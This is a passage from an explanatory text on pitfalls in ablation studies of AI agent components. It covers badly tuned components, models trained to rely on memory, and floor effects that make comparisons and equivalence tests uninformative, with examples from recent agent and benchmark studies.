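The component being tested can also be badly tuned. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) found that a component for revising plans did poorly because its trigger rule was badly set. An ablation would correctly show that this version added little, but a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that revising plans is useless.

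### Models trained with the part present

Removing memory from a model that learned to rely on it may hurt performance more than never giving it memory. *StackPlanner* (2026) has a coordinator trained by reinforcement learning and a memory of procedures from earlier tasks. Removing that memory lowered its scores by 2.2% to 8.5% on four sets of questions. To measure the memory's own contribution, researchers would compare this coordinator with one trained without memory from the start.

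That comparison is wrong for a user of an existing model. If the invoicing model's developer trained it with a search tool, its measured rate of 30% without tools may be lower than a differently trained model would achieve. But 30% is still the right forecast for the customer who calls this model without tools, although it is weak evidence about whether language models in general need a search tool for such work.

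### Scores at the floor

If the tasks are so hard that the bare model almost always fails, an ablation can't show whether anything makes it worse, and it may also miss small improvements. In Liu's experiment, the bare model scored 0.047 on its own and 0.010 with only a planning instruction added. Because the baseline was already near zero, we can infer almost nothing from that difference about how harmful planning would be on questions the model can answer.

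Floor effects also make equivalence tests misleading. Suppose the researcher gives the invoicing model much harder accounts, on which it never succeeds in a single call, with or without memory. The two configurations would pass any equivalence test, even if the notes helped the model get nine reminders out of ten right instead of five. Partial credit would show the difference, as would tasks on which the bare model succeeds perhaps a third of the time. The identical zeros of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on ComtradeBench have the same limitation.
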